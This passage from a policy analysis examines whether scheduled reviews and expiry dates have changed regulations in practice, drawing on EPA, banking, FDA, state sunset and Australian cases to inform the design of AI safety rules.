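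The greater legal danger is probably that a court will find the statute doesn't authorize the rule. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Schoonover and Viscusi expect courts to look harder at whether the policies behind an impact analysis fit what the statute allows. No general federal law tells an agency to regulate frontier models, so an agency would have to stretch an older law written for something else. If Congress passed a new law, Bull and Ellig's results suggest it could reduce the risk by stating which harms and costs count.

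OIRA would review the hypothetical hacking rule twice, which would take almost four months at 56 days per review. If the rule's fit to the technology halves every year, the reviews would have to make the rule about 24% better to make up for the delay. The analysis of leaded petrol did far more good than that, but nobody has shown an average gain close to that size across rules in general. If each review took only a few weeks, a much smaller improvement would be enough, and OIRA could work that fast if the agency involved OIRA's staff while drafting. Two reviews as long as the silica proposal's would take five years, and by then the fit would be about 3% of what it was.

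## Whether scheduled reviews happen and change rules

Advocates of provisional rules rely on governments' promises to review those rules later. Governments have made such promises for more than forty years, so there is a record of how well they kept them. For each scheme, the useful questions are whether officials finished the review on time, measured the rule's effects, and then changed the rule. A review that leaves a rule unchanged hasn't necessarily failed, because the rule may be working.

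### Air-quality standards

Congress told EPA to complete a "thorough review" of its limits on common air pollutants by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. An independent panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, examines the limits first. If EPA departs from the panel's advice in any important respect, it has to explain why, according to the federal appeals court's ruling in *Kentucky v. EPA* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

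The reviews are usually late. In a memo about the process, EPA (2018) admitted "routinely taking twice that time". A law firm's summary, Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), gives the position in April 2026 for five of the six pollutants. (The initials stand for the national air-quality standards.)

| Pollutant | Limit dates from | Last review finished | Result | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
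| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011 | No change | 2016 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 | No change | 2021 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2010 | 2018 | No change | 2023 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 | No change | 2024 |
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 | No change | 2025 |

All five EPA reviews are overdue. Environmental groups used to sue to make EPA complete overdue reviews. According to Jenner & Block, nobody has done so under the current Trump administration, because the groups expect to dislike the result. A deadline enforced by lawsuits therefore works only when someone who can sue wants the review.

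The sixth pollutant is particulate matter, or soot. In December 2020 EPA finished its scheduled review and kept the yearly limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The panel had split over whether the evidence justified a lower limit. President Biden took office a month later, and EPA reopened the question, replaced the panel's members and added a supplement on newer studies. The new members all agreed that 12 was too high, and in March 2024 EPA cut the limit to 9. After President Trump returned to office, EPA asked the court to strike down its own rule, and in June 2026 the court refused.

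Newer scientific studies and politics both played a part here. The panel is only partly independent because EPA can replace its members. When EPA announced measures to speed up the reviews in 2018, it also disbanded a separate expert panel that had advised its staff on particular pollutants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*.

EPA's scheduled review left the soot limit unchanged, but an unscheduled review changed it. The Clean Air Act lets EPA revise a limit early, and the D.C. Circuit held that an early revision does not require a thorough review of all the evidence. EPA may look only at the most relevant studies, because reviewing the others "could delay but not improve" the revision. In *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, Vargas (2026) says the ruling confirms that EPA can respond more quickly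 to new science. An AI law could likewise require full reviews at fixed intervals and let the regulator correct a single threshold or test between them.

Even this quicker route took 33 months, from EPA's announcement in June 2021 to the final rule. If a rule's fit to the technology halved every year, about 15% of that fit would remain after 33 months. The new limit has also had little effect so far. EPA had two years to decide which areas exceed it, so that states could plan their reductions, and it missed that deadline too. Silva (2026) reports in *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules* that the agency now has until early 2027. In August 2026 business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review the appeals court's ruling, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026).

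Some in Congress want to lengthen the timetable. Mondaq's *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments* describes a bill that would require the reviews every ten years instead of every five. The committee approved it by 27 votes to 23 in January 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Carter’s CLEAR Act advances to full House for action*. The longer interval would match EPA's actual pace, but it might also slow the agency further if EPA misses the new deadline as it has missed the current one.

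### Controls on toxic air pollution

The Clean Air Act has a second kind of review, for pollutants such as benzene and mercury that can cause cancer or other serious illness. EPA sets limits for each type of factory based on the control equipment available. At least every eight years, it must check whether better equipment exists and, if necessary, tighten the limits. For many types of factory, it must also review the remaining health risk eight years after setting the first limits.

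In November 2021, EPA had overdue reviews for 93 of 169 types of factory, 42 of them by five years or more, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022). It had not started reviews for 65 of the 93. Between 2015 and November 2021, it finished combined reviews of risk and equipment for 55 types, and all but one of those reviews followed a court order or a legal settlement. At that pace of about eight a year, EPA would need roughly 21 years to review all 169 types, although this estimate leaves out any reviews of equipment alone.

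EPA staff blamed the volume of work, litigation, a lack of resources and the priorities of each administration. The budget for these rules fell from $6.7 million in 2020 to $3.6 million in 2021. EPA had never worked out how many people it would need to meet the deadlines.

Only about 45% of the categories were up to date, which is a rough estimate of the chance of a review in the earlier two-period example. With that chance, the provisional rule that stays in force by default has an expected total cost of 16.4, compared with 20 for a permanent rule. Reviews this unreliable would still be worth scheduling, but only if the officials who carry them out follow the evidence.

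EPA's review of oil and gas facilities gives reason to doubt that scheduled reviews always happen and change rules. EPA last made substantive changes to the toxic emission limits for these facilities in 2012. Environmental groups sued in 2022 over the missing review, and EPA settled in 2023 by promising to complete it. In April 2026, EPA proposed revisions that it estimated would not reduce toxic emissions and might increase them.

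EPA knew that no limit covered some equipment at these sites, and had twice sent companies questions about it. *EPA Proposes to Limit Its Responsibility to Revise Hazardous Air Pollution Standards* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the agency now interprets the law as not requiring a review to address such equipment. As an alternative, EPA proposed limits based on what the industry could have achieved in 1999. In a 2020 case about pulp mills, the appeals court had described these reviews as a check on an agency that might otherwise put off its duties forever. The groups' lawsuit got them a review but not a stronger rule, and a court may have to decide whether the review covered enough.

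A one-off review has a different weakness, because the science can change afterwards. In 2006 EPA reviewed the cancer risk from plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide. Ten years later it classified the gas as a carcinogen, and in 2024 it reviewed the risk again and tightened the limits. EPA now argues that the law allows only one risk review for each type of factory, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026). On that basis it has proposed to drop the risk-based limits, in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026). In a separate rule for smaller chemical plants, EPA tightened controls on equipment in March 2026 but dropped the ethylene oxide limits it had proposed, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Rule Targets 15 Air Toxics, Drops Ethylene Oxide Limits* (2026).

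In February 2026 EPA also repealed amendments that had tightened the limits for coal- and oil-fired power stations, according to the official notice that Earthjustice attached to a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that the Senate declined to consider a resolution against the repeal. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to end private lawsuits under this part of the Act. Since 54 of the 55 combined reviews followed legal action, the bill would probably end most of the reviews, even though the eight-year deadline would remain.

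### Banking rules and payday loans

American bank regulators are more punctual. A 1996 law requires them to review their rules at least every ten years to find any that are outdated, unnecessary or too burdensome. They reported to Congress in 2007 and 2017, and began a third round in 2024. During the second round they shortened the quarterly report that small banks file from 85 pages to 61. They also raised the threshold for requiring a formal appraisal on a commercial property loan from $250,000 to $500,000, the first change since 1994.

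But the regulators mostly do this by inviting comments, and banks have more reason than anyone else to send them. The comments can show that a form is too long, but they are much less useful for finding out whether a rule is too weak or has prevented a bank from failing.

In 2017 the Financial Stability Board, a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, adopted a plan for evaluating the effects of the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. One of the first evaluations, in 2018, covered derivatives. Governments wanted banks to pass these contracts through clearing houses, which stand between the two parties and pay if one defaults. The evaluators found that another reform, a limit on banks' total borrowing, discouraged banks from offering clearing to their clients, because its calculation ignored collateral the clients had put up. In June 2019 the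 Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, changed the calculation.

That correction was small but hard to foresee, because it came from two rules working against each other. Later evaluations of the reforms for very large banks (2021) and of the Basel Committee's own capital rules (2022) mostly endorsed them.

In 2014 the EU began letting banks hold less capital against loans to small businesses, under a law that also required a review of the change. The European Banking Authority, which advises EU legislators, reported in 2016 that it had found no evidence of extra lending to small firms compared with large ones. But in 2019 the legislators extended the lower capital requirement to larger loans.

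The UK's cap on payday loans shows what a regulator can learn if it has data from before the rule. In January 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) limited charges to 0.8% of the loan per day, and total charges to the amount borrowed. It had chosen those figures using lenders' records of millions of loans, and had promised to review the cap in 2017. It published the review that July and kept the cap. It estimated that about 760,000 borrowers were together saving £150 million a year, and found no evidence that people who were refused loans were going to illegal lenders instead.

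The second finding is weaker than the first because people who borrow from illegal lenders have good reasons not to tell a regulator. The FCA was also judging its own rule. Even so, critics of the decision had figures they could dispute.

### Drugs approved on early evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug on condition that its benefits are reviewed later. Since 1992, it has offered accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company may sell the drug on evidence of an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that probably predicts a longer or better life. It must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they don't.

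Accelerated approval makes measuring outcomes part of the approval. It works better than most schemes, but slowly. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in *JAMA* in 2024 on 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, each with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still unresolved after a median of more than six years. Only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, so the FDA had converted at least nine on weaker evidence.

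Confirmatory trials for drugs given accelerated approval often run late. In 2022 the health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 of which had trials past their original completion date. Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw the drug, and it stayed on the market until April 2023.

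A company that can sell a drug before finishing its confirmatory trial has little reason to hurry, because it earns money in the meantime and may lose the product when the results arrive. Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that the trial start before approval, making companies report progress every six months, and speeding up withdrawal of approval.

An AI regulator could borrow the idea by letting a developer release a model on condition that the developer keeps testing it and reports what users do with it. But the regulator would need results within weeks, because a trial on the FDA's timetable would end long after most people had stopped using the model.

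### Reviews across a whole government

Governments have also ordered reviews of every rule of a certain kind, and these have generally done worse than the single-subject schemes above.

The oldest American example is the ten-year review of rules that heavily affect small firms, which Congress ordered in 1980. EPA's plans for 2026 include such reviews of its chemical accident rules and its emission standards for oil and gas sites, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA releases 2026 regulatory agenda*. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office studied nine agencies that had reported more than 1,300 reviews of all kinds over six years. Officials said voluntary reviews led to action more often than reviews the law required. They also complained of too little staff time and data.

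Officials find more to change when they choose which rules to review than when reviews are scheduled. This is probably only weak evidence against scheduled reviews, because officials choose rules they already suspect are wrong, while a schedule is meant to catch the rules nobody suspects.

President Obama ordered agencies in 2011 to look back at their significant rules, and they identified more than 500. Sam Batkins of the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, calculated that the 2015 round of reviews raised regulatory costs by $14.7 billion, according to a Cato Institute article. He thinks some agencies used the reviews as cover for new rules. The figure leaves out benefits, so it can't show that the changes were bad. A review that finds a rule too weak ought to raise its cost.

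Joseph Aldy, a Harvard economist, studied the Obama administration's reviews of existing rules in a 2014 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States. He found that agencies seldom measured what the old rule had done. They typically forecast the effects of the proposed change, which is another impact analysis. Fraas and colleagues, who draw on Aldy, note that every president since Jimmy Carter has urged agencies to reassess old rules, but that agencies have mostly not made a habit of it.

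In a 2018 report, the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and management, concluded that the European Commission's reviews of existing laws were well managed overall and compared well with those of most member states. But it found that legislators often wrote review clauses so vaguely that it was unclear what kind of review they wanted or when. Evaluators also lacked data, partly because the laws hadn't asked member states to collect it.

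### What the more useful reviews had in common

| Review | Evidence about effects | Who can enforce the date | Who reviews | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-quality limits | Published health studies | Anyone who sues | EPA, with an outside panel | EPA |
| Toxic air pollution | Mostly gathered during the review | Anyone who sues | EPA | EPA |
| US bank rules | Comments, many from banks | Congress | The regulators | The regulators, or Congress for statutes |
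| Payday-loan cap | Lenders' records from before and after | Nobody outside the FCA, in practice | FCA | FCA |
| Accelerated approval | A trial planned around approval | FDA, more easily since 2022 | Company runs the trial and FDA judges it | FDA |
| EU discount on small-business loans | Bank lending data | EU legislators | European Banking Authority | EU legislators |

Enforcement seems to determine whether a review happens. Congress gave EPA a clear legal deadline for reviewing its toxic pollution rules, but EPA still mostly waited for a lawsuit. The FCA met its deadline without being sued, but it had only one rule to review, which was popular, and it had publicly promised the review. An AI regulator with a handful of rules would be closer to the FCA's position. A law could make enforcement easier by requiring the regulator to publish its data on a fixed date, even if the review isn't finished,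 so that outsiders could do their own.

An independent reviewer matters most when the regulator doesn't want to know what a review would find. If the EPA rejects its panel's advice, it has to explain why publicly, and the courts can then test the explanation. The European Banking Authority was able to say plainly that a popular discount wasn't working, though legislators ignored the finding. AISI could be the independent reviewer for a rule on hacking tests, but only if ministers can't replace its leaders when they dislike a finding.

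The derivatives rule and the small-business discount fared differently largely because of who had the power to amend them. The Basel Committee could change its own standard, and did so seven months after the evaluation. The evidence on the EU discount went to a legislature that had other reasons to like the policy. California's review of its frontier AI law also leaves the decision to legislators.

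An enforceable deadline, an agency with power to amend the rule and newly collected data do not guarantee a good result. The oil and gas review had all three and still produced a proposal that would cut no emissions.

### Planning the data when the rule is adopted

Most studies of the effects of rules exist because the data happened to be available. Fraas and colleagues found that research on the cost of EPA's rules is mostly about power stations, because government agencies already collected detailed records for each boiler. They recommend that an agency decide, when it adopts a rule, which outcomes it will examine, how it will analyse them and what data it will need. Congress took a step towards this in a 2018 law requiring agencies to plan how they will gather evidence for policy. A 2019 bill would also have required a plan for reviewing each significant rule. The Cato Institute article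 reports that agencies rarely set measures of success in advance.

EPA divides its combined review of toxic pollution into nine phases, which take 34 to 74 months in total, according to its inspector general's report. Most phases vary by a few months at most, but collecting extra information from companies takes anywhere from no time to 28 months. If companies had been reporting that information all along, the longest review would take 46 months instead of 74. For a rule whose fit halves every year, about 7% of that fit would be left at the end instead of a little over 1%. Even 46 months is far too slow, so an AI regulator would need a shorter procedure as well as better data.

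A reviewer can't later recover data from before the rule if nobody recorded them. Suppose that nine of the 12 developers under the hypothetical hacking rule already ran adequate tests when officials adopted it. The rule then changed the behaviour of three developers and cost them $3 million a year each, or $9 million in total. If nobody recorded how many were already testing, a reviewer three years later will see 12 developers testing and may attribute all of that testing, and a cost of $36 million a year, to the rule.

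Before the rule takes effect, the regulator should ask each developer which hacking tests it ran on its recent models and what they cost. Once the rule is in force, each report could give the test result, what the developer changed because of it, and the staff time and computing used. Reports from a few developers just below the threshold would help show whether the threshold is in the right place. The regulator could collect these reports on a single form.

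American law gives agencies another reason to do this early. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to ask ten or more people or firms the same questions usually needs White House approval, which often takes six months or more. This requirement applies to questions sent to 12 developers. If the questions are part of the rule, the agency can get approval while it is writing the rule.

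### AI as a reviewer

Governments have begun to use AI to review old rules, which involves a great deal of reading. In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 60 days to identify rules that were unlawful or too burdensome. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk had led, planned to use an AI tool to go through about 200,000 federal regulations, find those that no statute required, and help eliminate half of the total by January 2026. At the housing department, the tool had produced decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks.

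A housing department employee told the *Post* that the tool had made several errors, in some places flagging correct rules as misunderstandings of the law by the officials who wrote them.

State and local governments have tried narrower versions. In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered an AI review to find state rules that contradicted a statute, duplicated one another or could be simplified. In San Francisco, the city attorney worked with Stanford researchers to search the city's code for every report it requires officials to write. They found more than 500, and after staff checked them with the departments concerned, the city attorney proposed abolishing over a third. This is a sensible use of AI because people could easily check each result and a mistake would do little harm.

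Accuracy becomes a bigger problem when most of the rules are sound. Suppose that 10,000 of 200,000 sections are obsolete, and that a tool catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 obsolete sections and 9,500 sound ones, so half of its recommendations would be wrong. If a lawyer spent an hour on each, checking them would take 19,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. That is much less work than reading everything, but somebody has to do it. The models available in late 2026 are much stronger than those behind the 2025 tools and would probably make fewer legal mistakes.

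The other limitation is that these tools compare a rule's text with other texts, and better models would not fix that. The tools can identify a rule that no statute requires, but they can't determine whether it has saved lives. The leaded petrol limits and the UK's payday loan cap would have passed or failed such a test for reasons unrelated to what they achieved. AI could help more with outcomes if regulators gave it regular reports to analyse. For example, it could compare developers' test results each month and alert officials when a test no longer separates strong models from weak ones.

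AI could also speed up the changes that follow a review. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. In EPA's timetable, writing a proposal takes 12 to 15 months, and AI could shorten much of that. The public comment period takes three more months, and the two White House reviews can take up to three months each. These steps could still take nine months even if the analysis and drafting took no time, and a rule whose fit halves every year would lose about 40% of its fit over that period.

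## Whether expiry dates force rules to be updated

When EPA misses a review date, its rule stays in force and the worst likely consequence is a lawsuit. If the rule had an expiry clause, it would lapse. Supporters expect this threat to make officials finish their reviews and legislators reconsider laws they would otherwise leave alone. Governments have tried expiry clauses for about fifty years, mostly on subjects far from AI.

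### What changes when a law can run out

Suppose the two chambers of a legislature must agree on how strict an AI testing law should be, on a scale from 0 (no law) to 10. The House would prefer 8, the Senate would prefer 4, and the current law is at 7. If the law is permanent, the House rejects any move towards 4 and nothing changes. If the law is about to expire, rejecting the Senate's offer would leave the House with 0, so it will probably accept 4. The House can also push for a stricter law, because the Senate would take anything below 8 over no law at all. The law could therefore end up anywhere from 4 to 8, depending on which chamber is more willing to let it lapse, even if neither has learned anything new about AI.

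Gersen (2007) argues that temporary statutes also give the legislature more power over agencies, which must keep returning to it for permission. Adler and Walker (2020) favour this because agencies otherwise apply decades-old statutes to problems their drafters never considered. Kysar (2011), however, argues that expiry dates don't tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility.

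Whether an expiry date leads to an update depends largely on how the rule is renewed. If renewal takes a legislative vote, anyone who can block the bill can demand something in return for letting it pass. If an agency only has to find that the rule is still needed, the result depends on how many staff the agency has and how much evidence the finding requires. A minister's signature is the quickest method, but it can extend a rule that nobody has reviewed.

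### Agencies and boards in the American states

In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which set dates for abolishing agencies and licensing boards unless the legislature renewed them. By 1982, 36 states had some version of this law (McMurtry 2002, *Federal Sunset Proposals*). In Colorado a new board gets a repeal date within ten years, and a state office starts reviewing the board about two years before that date (LegiSource, *Sunset Review*).

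Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected results from 11 states between 2005 and 2014. Of 505 reviews, 104 (21%) ended with the state abolishing a board or law. Ohio, which reviews many small committees, accounts for 79 of the 104. Without Ohio, the share is about 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware together held 48 reviews and abolished nothing.

Abolition is a poor measure of whether expiry leads to updating, since a legislature can change a board while renewing it. Baugus and Bose also looked at 15 review reports, which they admit were not a scientific sample. Seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five to renewal without either, two to abolition and one to a postponement.

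A review can take several thousand hours, and some states decided that it wasn't worth the effort. Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Carolina, South Carolina and Wyoming had repealed their sunset laws by 2010, and Florida did so in 2011. In a 2009 dissertation, Jonathan Waller found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

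A newer study by Jones and Quandt reports a far larger effect, associating sunset laws with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years, based on about 60 years of data, according to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. That is hard to believe of laws used mostly to review licensing boards. The estimate shrinks meaningfully when they leave out poorly matched states, and some groups of states show negative effects. Their finding that gains taper off after about five years is more plausible, because the first round of reviews clears out the obviously useless boards and agencies then learn how to pass later reviews.

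### Texas

Texas has the best-known programme. Its Sunset Advisory Commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, and the state has abolished 42 agencies and programmes, equal to 7% of the reviews, according to the commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. It merged or transferred another 54. More relevantly, 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001 have become law. That rate is much higher than most scheduled reviews achieve, though the commission chooses its own recommendations and may avoid ones unlikely to pass.

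The recommendations pass because they are in the same bill that continues the agency. The threat of abolition is stronger for some agencies than for others. In the 2024–25 round the legislature continued the Department of Criminal Justice for 12 years, according to the commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025), but presumably nobody had expected Texas to abolish the department, which runs its prisons.

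People also use bills that must pass to push for unrelated measures. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups use these bills to make government larger. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a routine bill that would have kept the state's medical board and several other agencies in existence. He wanted to force a special session in which legislators could vote on which toilets transgender people may use. He got the session and the agencies survived, but the toilet bill failed.

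In 2019 the Texas legislature failed to agree on a bill about the State Board of Plumbing Examiners, so the board and the state's plumbing law were set to expire. Governor Greg Abbott kept both going by executive order, citing the need for plumbers after Hurricane Harvey, which had struck almost two years earlier.

### Whole codes of regulations

Expiry dates on rules are a closer comparison for AI safety rules than expiry dates on agencies. Most Australian federal regulations expire on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after their tenth anniversary (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2025). To keep a regulation, an agency must have it remade before then or ask the Attorney-General's Department for a deferral.

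*Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?*, by Stephen Argument, reports that an official review in 2017 found 2,024 regulations had come up for expiry. Agencies had let 413 lapse, repealed 340 and replaced 462. So about 60% changed status, though a replacement can be nearly identical to the original. Argument, who advised a Senate committee that checks regulations, gives the example of a minister who remade a safety code for seafarers nine days before it was due to expire. The code's text, over 200 pages long, was unchanged, and the explanation took up two pages.

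The Copyright Regulations went better. The department took a one-year deferral, published a draft, consulted widely and issued a rewritten version in December 2017. Preparation seems to explain the difference, since both sets of officials had known the expiry date for years.

The most important rules were often exempted from expiry. Australia's Migration Regulations were due to expire in October 2018, but in 2016 the government exempted them, arguing that a rewrite would be costly and would unsettle millions of visa holders. It exempted the Corporations Regulations the next year. The minister also said the migration rules were up to date because officials amended them so often, but one objection is that remaking them should then have been easy. An AI regulator could use the government's argument about any rule it didn't want to reopen.

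North Carolina, one of the states that gave up reviewing agencies, returned to expiry in 2013 and applied it to rules. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *GS 150B-21.3A*, each agency must decide at least every ten years whether each of its rules is necessary. A rule expires if the agency doesn't do the review, so neglect has the same effect as a decision to repeal. Three chapters of rules belonging to the Council of State, a body of the state's elected executive officials, expired automatically on 30 October 2025 because nobody had reviewed them, according to the Rules Review Commission's *Minutes-October 2025* (2025). The minutes don't record whether anybody had wanted to keep the rules.

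Idaho's entire administrative code expires every 1 July. For years the legislature renewed it with a single "going-home" bill at the end of each session, so more than 8,000 pages depended on one vote and got no real scrutiny. In 2019 the legislature adjourned without passing the bill because the House wanted future rules to need the approval of both chambers and the Senate disagreed (Davlin, 2019). All 736 chapters were due to lapse within three months.

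Governor Brad Little then decided which rules to reissue. The House had started the fight to get more control over regulation but, as Davlin observed, gave much of that control to the governor. In June his administration republished 595 chapters, according to Idaho Education News (2019). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Beauty of Regulatory Sunsets* (2026) reports that Idaho's code had shrunk by a quarter by 2020 and by 38% by 2024. Its author, Alex Adams, ran the state's budget office during the cuts.

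That is the largest change in any of these cases, and it began by accident. But Adams measures it in pages, which doesn't show whether the cuts affected safety or saved money. Some cuts were trivial, such as the deletion of provisions whose dates had already passed. He also says that many other states have turned such reviews into a box-ticking exercise, and he credits Idaho's result to a governor who wanted cuts. Little stopped most new rules for a year to let the effort settle, which an AI regulator could not safely do.

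### Drug review fees

The most successful expiry clause is probably in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency commits to deadlines. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, which it did in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022.

Each renewal changed the terms. The original target was to review 90% of standard applications within 12 months by 1997, and the next agreement cut that to ten months. In 2002 the FDA was allowed to spend some of the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. In 2012 the two sides loosened the target for new drug substances by starting the ten-month clock about two months later, and they added meetings during the review. Congress's auditors found that the typical approval time for a standard new drug substance fell from about 27 months in 1993 to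 about 14 in 2001.

The expiry date works here because a lapse would hurt everyone who has to agree. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's drug review work, so without them the agency would have to dismiss reviewers and companies would wait longer for decisions. Negotiations begin about two years before the law expires, and the FDA must send Congress a finished proposal by the January before expiry. The FDA also publishes its performance against the targets every year. Even so, President Biden signed the 2022 renewal on the last possible day.

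The system is also biased towards speed, because the companies that pay help to choose the targets and speed is what they want most. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed their data. An AI law that had developers pay for testing and negotiate how long it could take would face the same suspicion.

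### The health department's 2021 rule

On 19 January 2021, the day before President Trump's first term ended, the US health department issued a rule that put an expiry date on nearly all of its own regulations. Each regulation would lapse unless officials assessed it within ten years of its issue or last review. Officials had five years to assess older regulations, so the first mass expiry would have come around the end of 2026.

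The department could cite a real problem, since it had mostly not done the ten-year small-business reviews that Congress ordered in 1980. A search of its regulations with an AI tool also showed that officials had never edited 85% of those written before 1990, and that nearly 300 cross-references were broken.

But the department had about 18,000 regulations, counting each section separately, and roughly 12,400 of them were more than ten years old. To finish those in five years, staff would have had to review about ten every working day. When it proposed the rule, the department put the cost at nearly $26 million over ten years. That is about $2,100 for each old section, compared with the roughly $720,000 an agency spends on analysing one major new rule. A rule can contain many sections, but $2,100 would still pay for little more than reading the text of one and consulting a colleague.

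Santa Clara County in California and several health groups sued in March 2021. They argued that the department was arranging to repeal thousands of rules without giving the reasons American law normally requires, and that hospitals, states and patients could not plan around rules that might expire. The new administration postponed the rule, then withdrew it in May 2022 after concluding that the original analysis had understated the work. The rule never took effect, so nobody knows how many regulations would have lapsed. At that workload, though, it would probably have led to hurried renewals or accidental repeals, with little revision.

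### Terrorism insurance and chemical plants

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged very high prices for it. Congress responded in 2002 with a three-year programme under which the government would share the losses from a large attack. It renewed the programme in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, most recently until the end of 2027.

The "temporary" law has therefore become close to permanent, but its terms have changed a good deal. In 2003, an insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and $500 million of losses from a large attack would have paid losses up to 7% of its premiums ($70 million) plus 10% of the remaining $430 million, for a total of $113 million. Under the terms since 2020, it would pay losses up to 20% of its premiums ($200 million) plus 20% of the remaining $300 million, for a total of $260 million. The government's share falls from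 $387 million to $240 million. Most of the extra cost to insurers came from concessions that the programme's supporters had to make to its critics to get the law renewed. By 2019 the market had settled, and Congress renewed the law with almost no changes.

The programme also lapsed once, for 12 days, after Senator Tom Coburn blocked its renewal at the end of 2014. The new Congress then revived it. Nothing happened during the gap, so it did little harm.

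A federal security programme for chemical plants, begun in 2007, required about 3,200 high-risk sites to have approved plans for keeping explosives and poisons away from terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension quickly in the Senate, and the programme ended on 28 July. Inspectors lost the power to enter plants, and companies could no longer check workers against the government's terrorist watch list. Two years later Congress had still not restored the programme. Of all these cases, this one should most worry supporters of expiry dates for AI safety rules, because the programme ended although almost every legislator who voted wanted to keep it, and the public it protected had no vote on the matter and little idea that it had ended.

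### The 2025 order on energy rules

President Trump's April 2025 order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (White House, 2025), required ten agencies to add expiry dates to energy regulations. An existing regulation would lapse a year after the agency set the date, unless the agency asked for comments on the regulation's costs and benefits and chose to extend it. Each extension could last up to five years, and an agency could grant any number of them.

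The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity and gas networks, picked 53 regulations to be given expiry dates. Many were obsolete or referred to provisions that no longer existed, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Sunsets 53 Regulations in Response to April Executive Order* (2025). The rule's estimated cost and benefit were both zero, according to Ballotpedia's summary (2025). The commission dropped the expiry date from one regulation after a serious objection (Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, 2025). The other 52 were due to lapse on 5 December 2026 unless the commission extended them.

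The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set 8 January 2027 as the date for its own list and specified when future rules must carry an expiry date, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026). It too withdrew one provision from the list (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026).

The Department of Energy's attempt was more ambitious but got less far. In May 2026 it tried to add expiry dates to regulations in 28 parts of the federal code through a fast procedure that works only if nobody seriously objects. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the rule after objections, before its July start date. The department could still pursue the change through a slower procedure. In a letter published by the California Attorney General (2026), a group of state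 attorneys general complained that the department had not considered the regulations one by one, an argument that resembles the one against the health department's rule.

Agencies have so far found it easy to attach expiry dates to rules that no longer have any effect. This is a useful way to clear out obsolete rules, but it doesn't test whether an expiry date makes officials improve a rule that still matters.

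### AI laws with an expiry date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 with a repeal date one year later. It required people in licensed occupations, such as doctors, to tell clients when they were dealing with generative AI. It also created a state office that can relax rules for companies trying out AI products. In 2025 the legislature moved the repeal date to 1 July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty to higher-risk conversations.

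This looks like the process that supporters of expiry describe, and it took only a year. But the legislature meets every year and made the main changes in a separate bill, so it might have made them without the expiry date. If the legislature does nothing before the new date, both the act and the office will expire.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department could change the tests in the meantime, so the expiry date would prompt Congress to decide whether to keep the programme but would do little to keep the tests current. If one senator blocked the renewal, as happened with the chemical plants, the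 testing duty would end regardless of what the models could do by then.

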